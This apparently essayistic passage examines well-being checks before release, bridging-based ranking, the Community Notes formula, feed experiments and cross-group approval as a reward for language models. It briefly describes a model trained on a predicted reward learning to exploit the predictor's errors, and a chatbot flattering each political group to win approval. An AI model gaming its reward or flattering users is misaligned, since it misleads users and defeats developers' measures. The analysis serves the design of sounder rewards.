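These problems are much worse when well-being is used as a training reward. As with delayed surveys, answers would be rare and late, so training would need a predictor to stand in for them, and the model would learn to exploit the predictor's errors. A check before release only has to compare two versions, and the model isn't trained on the result. A company that tests many versions and keeps the best-scoring one will still favour versions that score well by luck or by influencing the answers, but choosing among a few versions selects for this far less strongly than training on millions of scored replies.

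Checking a new version's effect on well-being still takes many people and a long time. To detect an effect of 0.02 SD at a survey response rate of 2%, a company would have to invite about 2 million people in each group, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't. It would also have to wait for slow harms to appear. A practical compromise is to release the new version but keep a random group on the old one for six months. This would reveal slow harms, but only after most users had been exposed to them.

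Measures of specific harms can detect effects that measures of general well-being miss. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works", because reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers is possible but raising their general well-being is very hard. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change. A company could therefore test for specific harms it has reason to expect, such as lost sleep or less time with friends, and use a broad measure to look for harms it hasn't thought of.

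A company should also decide beforehand how large a loss would stop the release. With 39,000 answers in each group, the margin of error is about 0.014 SD. If the new version scored 0.01 SD lower, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the true loss could be as large as 0.024 SD. If the company had set a limit of 0.02 SD, it would have to hold the release or collect more answers. Without a limit, it could report that it had found no significant harm.

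## Ranking by approval across opposed groups

Well-being surveys take months, but a platform can learn within hours whether an item pleases people who usually disagree with each other. Bridging-based ranking gives more weight to this shared approval, so a joke that delights one political camp and insults the other scores badly however many likes it gets.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. They consider "diverse approval" a particularly promising sign of it. This means that people approve of something written by an author they would normally disagree with. They can approve of it without agreeing with it, as when someone who opposes a tax approves of a fair explanation of the case for it. Majority approval is not enough, because a large group can form a majority without approval from anyone in a smaller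 opposing group.

Tools other than social media feeds have used this idea for years. YourView, a discussion site for the 2013 Australian election, gave participants a higher credibility score when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue. Polis, a tool used for public consultations in Taiwan, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote on each other's comments, then shows how much support each comment has in each group.

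### Why anger between camps stops paying

Suppose two camps of equal size see the same two posts, with these invented response rates.

| Post | Likes from camp A | Likes from camp B | Replies from camp A | Replies from camp B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunt aimed at camp B | 40% | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| Report on flood repairs | 18% | 18% | 3% | 3% |

The taunt has a higher average like rate than the report, 20.5% against 18%. A simple bridging rule would score each post by the lower of its two like rates, which gives the taunt 1% and the report 18%. The taunt's score would rise only if more of camp B liked it, so making camp A more enthusiastic or camp B angrier wouldn't help.

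The same rule fails if the platform applies it to replies. The taunt then scores 6% and the report 3%, because camp A's cheers and camp B's insults both count. Bridging corrects for who is responding but not for whether they are pleased, so it needs a signed input, such as a like or a "helpful" rating.

Engagement from a mixed audience can still be informative when most of it is friendly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality, with less bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Several platforms at their workshop had built measures of diverse engagement, and participants generally thought that it was associated with quality.

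### The Community Notes formula

The best-documented bridging system is Community Notes, which adds short corrections or context to misleading posts on X. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

The software is never told anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from the ratings by fitting this model:

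predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The general mean, μ, is the same for everyone. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The viewpoint factors, fᵤ for the rater and fₙ for the note, are positions on a single line. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term, iₙ, is the helpfulness left after the model accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint.

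Only the note term counts towards the main threshold. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note qualifies as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings and stay hidden. The full system has further checks, including a requirement that fₙ be between −0.5 and 0.5.

For a small example, let μ = 0.2 and suppose all raters are equally generous, so that iᵤ = 0. Ninety raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and ten have −1. Everyone in the larger camp rates the first note helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it not helpful. In each camp, 60% rate the second note helpful and 40% rate it somewhat helpful, for an average of 0.8.

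For the first note, the model has to satisfy

0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0,

which gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5. For the second note, both camps average 0.8, so iₙ = 0.6 and fₙ = 0.

| Note | Average of all 100 ratings | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by the larger camp | 0.90 | 0.30 | No |
| Moderately liked by both | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |

An ordinary vote would have favoured the first note. In this two-camp case, the note term is the average of the two camps' averages, minus μ, so ten raters on one side count as much as ninety on the other.

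If the smaller camp hadn't rated the first note at all, the ratings would only show that iₙ + fₙ = 0.8. A penalty on large values then decides how to divide the 0.8. The model minimises 0.15 × iₙ² + 0.03 × fₙ², which makes it cheaper to attribute support to viewpoint than to helpfulness. The result is iₙ ≈ 0.13 and fₙ ≈ 0.67, so unanimous support from one side gets a note almost nowhere. (The first calculation left out this penalty, which hardly matters when both camps have rated a note many times.)

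The formula also shows why the ratings must have a sign. If X swapped "helpful" and "not helpful" throughout the data, the model would find almost exactly the same two camps but give its highest note terms to notes that both camps disliked.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Notes that pass this test seem to be better than notes that don't. In 2022, Twitter's researchers found that notes chosen this way scored higher on helpfulness and on correcting false information, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites emerging evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. Raters also seem to care about sources. In research cited in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times as high for notes that linked to an outside source, and notes that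 linked to heavily biased sources did worse whichever side the bias favoured.

Coverage is much weaker. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 1.85 million notes written up to January 2025. X had rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. Yet 59.7% of individual ratings were "helpful", so raters often liked notes that never won support from both sides. Andreou and Sirivianos found a publication rate of 10.85% in data up to June 2026, but they excluded notes with very few ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show that coverage has improved.

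Contested subjects may fare worst. Poynter (2024) examined 166 posts about the US election that received notes on election day, each with at least one heavily rated note. Only 24 of the 849 notes were rated helpful. Some of the others deserved to stay hidden, since only 55 of the posts made claims that could be checked, but 24 is still few for a day when so many people wanted reliable information.

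Small languages have a different problem, which is that too few people rate their notes. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, X published 7.76% of Greek notes. After adjusting for how many ratings each note received, they put the figure at 11.68%, above the global rate, so the formula itself does not put Greek notes at a disadvantage.

Published notes reduce the resharing of the posts they correct, according to research that Andreou and Sirivianos cite. The overall benefit depends on how soon the note appears. If a note halves later resharing but appears after three quarters of the resharing has happened, it prevents only an eighth of the total. Waiting for raters from both sides makes notes more trustworthy but also delays them.

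X has let AI programs propose notes since 2025, though people still rate the notes and the same threshold applies. This makes it easier to cover more posts, and sooner. But it doesn't add raters, and 88.1% of notes are already waiting for ratings, so many more AI-written notes could leave each note with fewer raters.

Other companies, including Meta, TikTok and Google, have adopted similar systems. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that its system looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, and counts a person's ratings only after they have submitted ten. Outsiders can check X's system closely because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the algorithm and matched 99.7% of the statuses on the live site. Meta and TikTok had released neither their algorithms nor their ratings by December 2025, according to a submission published by the Oversight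 Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

### Field experiments on feeds

Evidence from notes may not carry over to feeds, because notes are corrections that people judge for helpfulness, while most posts in a feed are jokes, news and photographs. Two large field experiments are often cited in support of bridging in feeds, but neither ranked posts by actual approval from opposed groups.

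The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment by Stray and colleagues, came closest. The alternatives it tested slightly narrowed the gap in warmth between American parties when their results were pooled, but they worked in different ways. The table shows each one's effect on an index of polarisation and on daily time spent on X.

| Alternative ranking | Polarisation | Time on X |
|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 SD | +9 seconds |
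| Moved constructive ones up and toxic ones down | −0.042 SD | +29 seconds |
| Added posts that defied political stereotypes | −0.020 SD | +21 seconds |
| Added reliable news | −0.044 SD | +11 seconds |
| "Diverse Approval" | −0.011 SD | −30 seconds |

Only the second and fourth rankings reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount. Diverse Approval, the one based most directly on the theory of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect and was the only one to reduce time on X. Each polarisation figure has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so the estimates are too imprecise to show that Diverse Approval works less well than the others.

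Diverse Approval was also a weak test of the theory. It replaced political posts with others that GPT-4o mini expected both parties to like. The model predicted how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post, and a post qualified if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for both. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against the views of real Republicans and Democrats. The question also mixed value with engagement, so a post that infuriated both sides might have scored well on part of it. The null result is therefore stronger evidence about the model's predictions of approval than about approval itself.

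The other experiment is the one on hostile partisan posts mentioned earlier, published in *Science* in 2025. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, as they describe in an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

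Participants first used an unaltered feed for three days. For the next week, some had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds, while others had extra hostile posts added. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Warmth towards the other party, after the week | Anger while scrolling | Sadness while scrolling |
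|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | −5.05 | −3.68 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | +5.13 | +4.38 |

All these differences were statistically significant, though the confidence intervals for warmth nearly reached zero. The effects on anger and sadness, also measured on 100-point scales, had faded by the final survey. Neither change significantly affected how much people used X, reposted or liked posts.

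Piccardi and colleagues show that removing hostile material makes a feed less upsetting and people a little warmer towards their opponents. But their method uses a classifier that scores posts by content, so it would demote a hostile post even if both parties approved of it and leave alone a polite post that only one party liked. The most successful re-ranking by Stray and colleagues also used classifiers to penalise insults and moral outrage. The evidence from feeds therefore supports demoting hostility more strongly than it supports rewarding agreement across groups.

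### Agreement is not truth or welfare

Two camps can agree on something false or cruel. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of left-wing and right-wing people who share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. They accept that bridging may need extra constraints in such cases, and that it may be the wrong goal where accuracy matters far more than mutual understanding. People who rate notes consider sources and accuracy directly, which probably explains why the notes they approve tend to be true. A like on an ordinary post doesn't show that anyone has judged its sources or accuracy.

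Bridging could also fill a feed with harmless trivia, since almost everyone approves of cat videos. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest combining diverse approval with signals that favour depth. A platform could also apply bridging only to political posts, where division is the problem, as the Diverse Approval experiment did.

The link with welfare is weaker still. Ranking by diverse approval corrects for whose approval counts, but it still relies on approval at the moment of viewing. People in two opposed groups may all enjoy the same endless short videos and later regret losing the evening to them.

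Ovadya and Thorburn mention an intervention that made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of partisan violence. For this reason, they recommend tracking several measures of division.

### Minorities and the choice of division

The worked example shows that bridging can protect a minority, since ten raters stopped a note that ninety had endorsed. But it protects only a minority that forms one end of the line. Suppose wheelchair users, who belong to both political camps, want attention for a post about broken lifts at a station. Nobody opposes them, but most people in either camp scroll past, so a rule that rewards broad approval ranks the post below one that everybody mildly likes.

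Raters may also feel pressure to conform. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that raters who marked a note as helpful can receive negative feedback if X's algorithm later classes it as not helpful. Raters who want a good record therefore have a reason to predict the consensus instead of giving their honest opinion. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument that this pushes minority raters towards the majority's view, along with a proposal to weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement.

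Some critics object to the goal of bridging because fierce conflict has sometimes driven social change. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it or move everyone to the centre. They add that ranking by engagement also shapes conflict but rarely faces the same scrutiny. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle who should decide which conflicts are constructive.

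Whether two raters count as opposed depends on the divisions that the software models. X models a single dimension, and Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by refitting the core model with two dimensions to 212.9 million ratings. The first dimension matched the left-right divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second was largely independent of the first and improved predictions of held-out ratings, but a third added little.

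Two left-wing raters may differ on whether they trust public health agencies. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have bridged a real disagreement, but a model that places raters only on a left–right line treats them as two people who always agree.

The second division also affects which notes appear. Among heavily rated notes that barely split left and right, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model would show that people at one end of it supported the unpublished notes, but it would not necessarily get those notes published. Their note terms were low in both versions of the model, and some may have been less helpful. X would then have to decide whether to publish a note that both left and right support but that divides people by trust. Requiring agreement on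 both lines would make notes harder to publish, and coverage is already low.

### Coordinated raters

Fake likes are easy to produce in bulk, but a bridging system is harder to manipulate because it also requires support from people with different rating histories. Selvam and colleagues, whose team includes X employees, show that coordinated accounts can still sometimes fake the agreement across viewpoints that the core formula measures. They also report that X has deployed countermeasures.

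Blocking a note should be easier than promoting one, because a note needs approval from both sides and a campaign only has to remove one side's. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note earned helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though other raters might have changed the result. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. X now holds back some newly helpful notes while it gathers more ratings, which makes their status more stable but delays them further.

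### Cross-group approval as a reward for language models

A feed has to find text that opposed groups might accept, but a language model can write it. Researchers have tried this with Community Notes by having a model draft many versions of a note, predicting how a simulated jury of raters would judge each one, and scoring the predictions with X's own formula. The highest-scoring draft should appeal most across viewpoints, but the predictions may overrate it, so real people still need to rate it.

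The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, drafts statements for small groups of people who disagree. Each member writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a winner by treating the predicted rankings as votes. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the language model revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The method is similar to bridging, but it counts every member's vote equally, whether or not they usually agree with the others.

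Developers could also build cross-group approval into the reward for a general chatbot. The simplest version replaces average approval with the lowest approval in any group:

reward = min(P(approval in group 1), P(approval in group 2)).

Suppose 80% of users belong to group 1 and the rest to group 2. A partisan answer has a 90% chance of approval in group 1 and a 30% chance in group 2, while a fairer answer has a 65% chance in both. Training on average approval favours the partisan answer, by 0.78 to 0.65. Training on the lower of the two groups' approval rates favours the fairer answer, by 0.65 to 0.30. MaxMin-RLHF applies this principle by training a model to increase the reward of whichever group has the lowest reward.

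To rank answers by approval across opposed groups, both groups must judge the same answer. Thumbs-up data come only from the person who asked. A chatbot that can guess a user's politics could therefore earn high approval in both groups by telling each what it wants to hear. Developers would have to show a sample of answers to people on the other side, with the original users' permission, or train a model to predict how those people would respond.

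The reward would also encourage vagueness. An answer that lists two opinions and commits to neither may offend nobody, even when the evidence clearly favours one. A separate reward for correctness would limit this on factual questions but help less on moral ones.

Dividing raters by politics is the wrong way to catch most sycophancy. Left-wing and right-wing users may both enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, so flattery could score well on the minimum. The people who would object have a different stake in the answer, such as an investor who might lose money on the plan or, in the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the other person in the quarrel. A developer could ask raters to judge advice about a dispute from each side's position, without telling them which side had asked for it, and reward only the advice they found fair from both.
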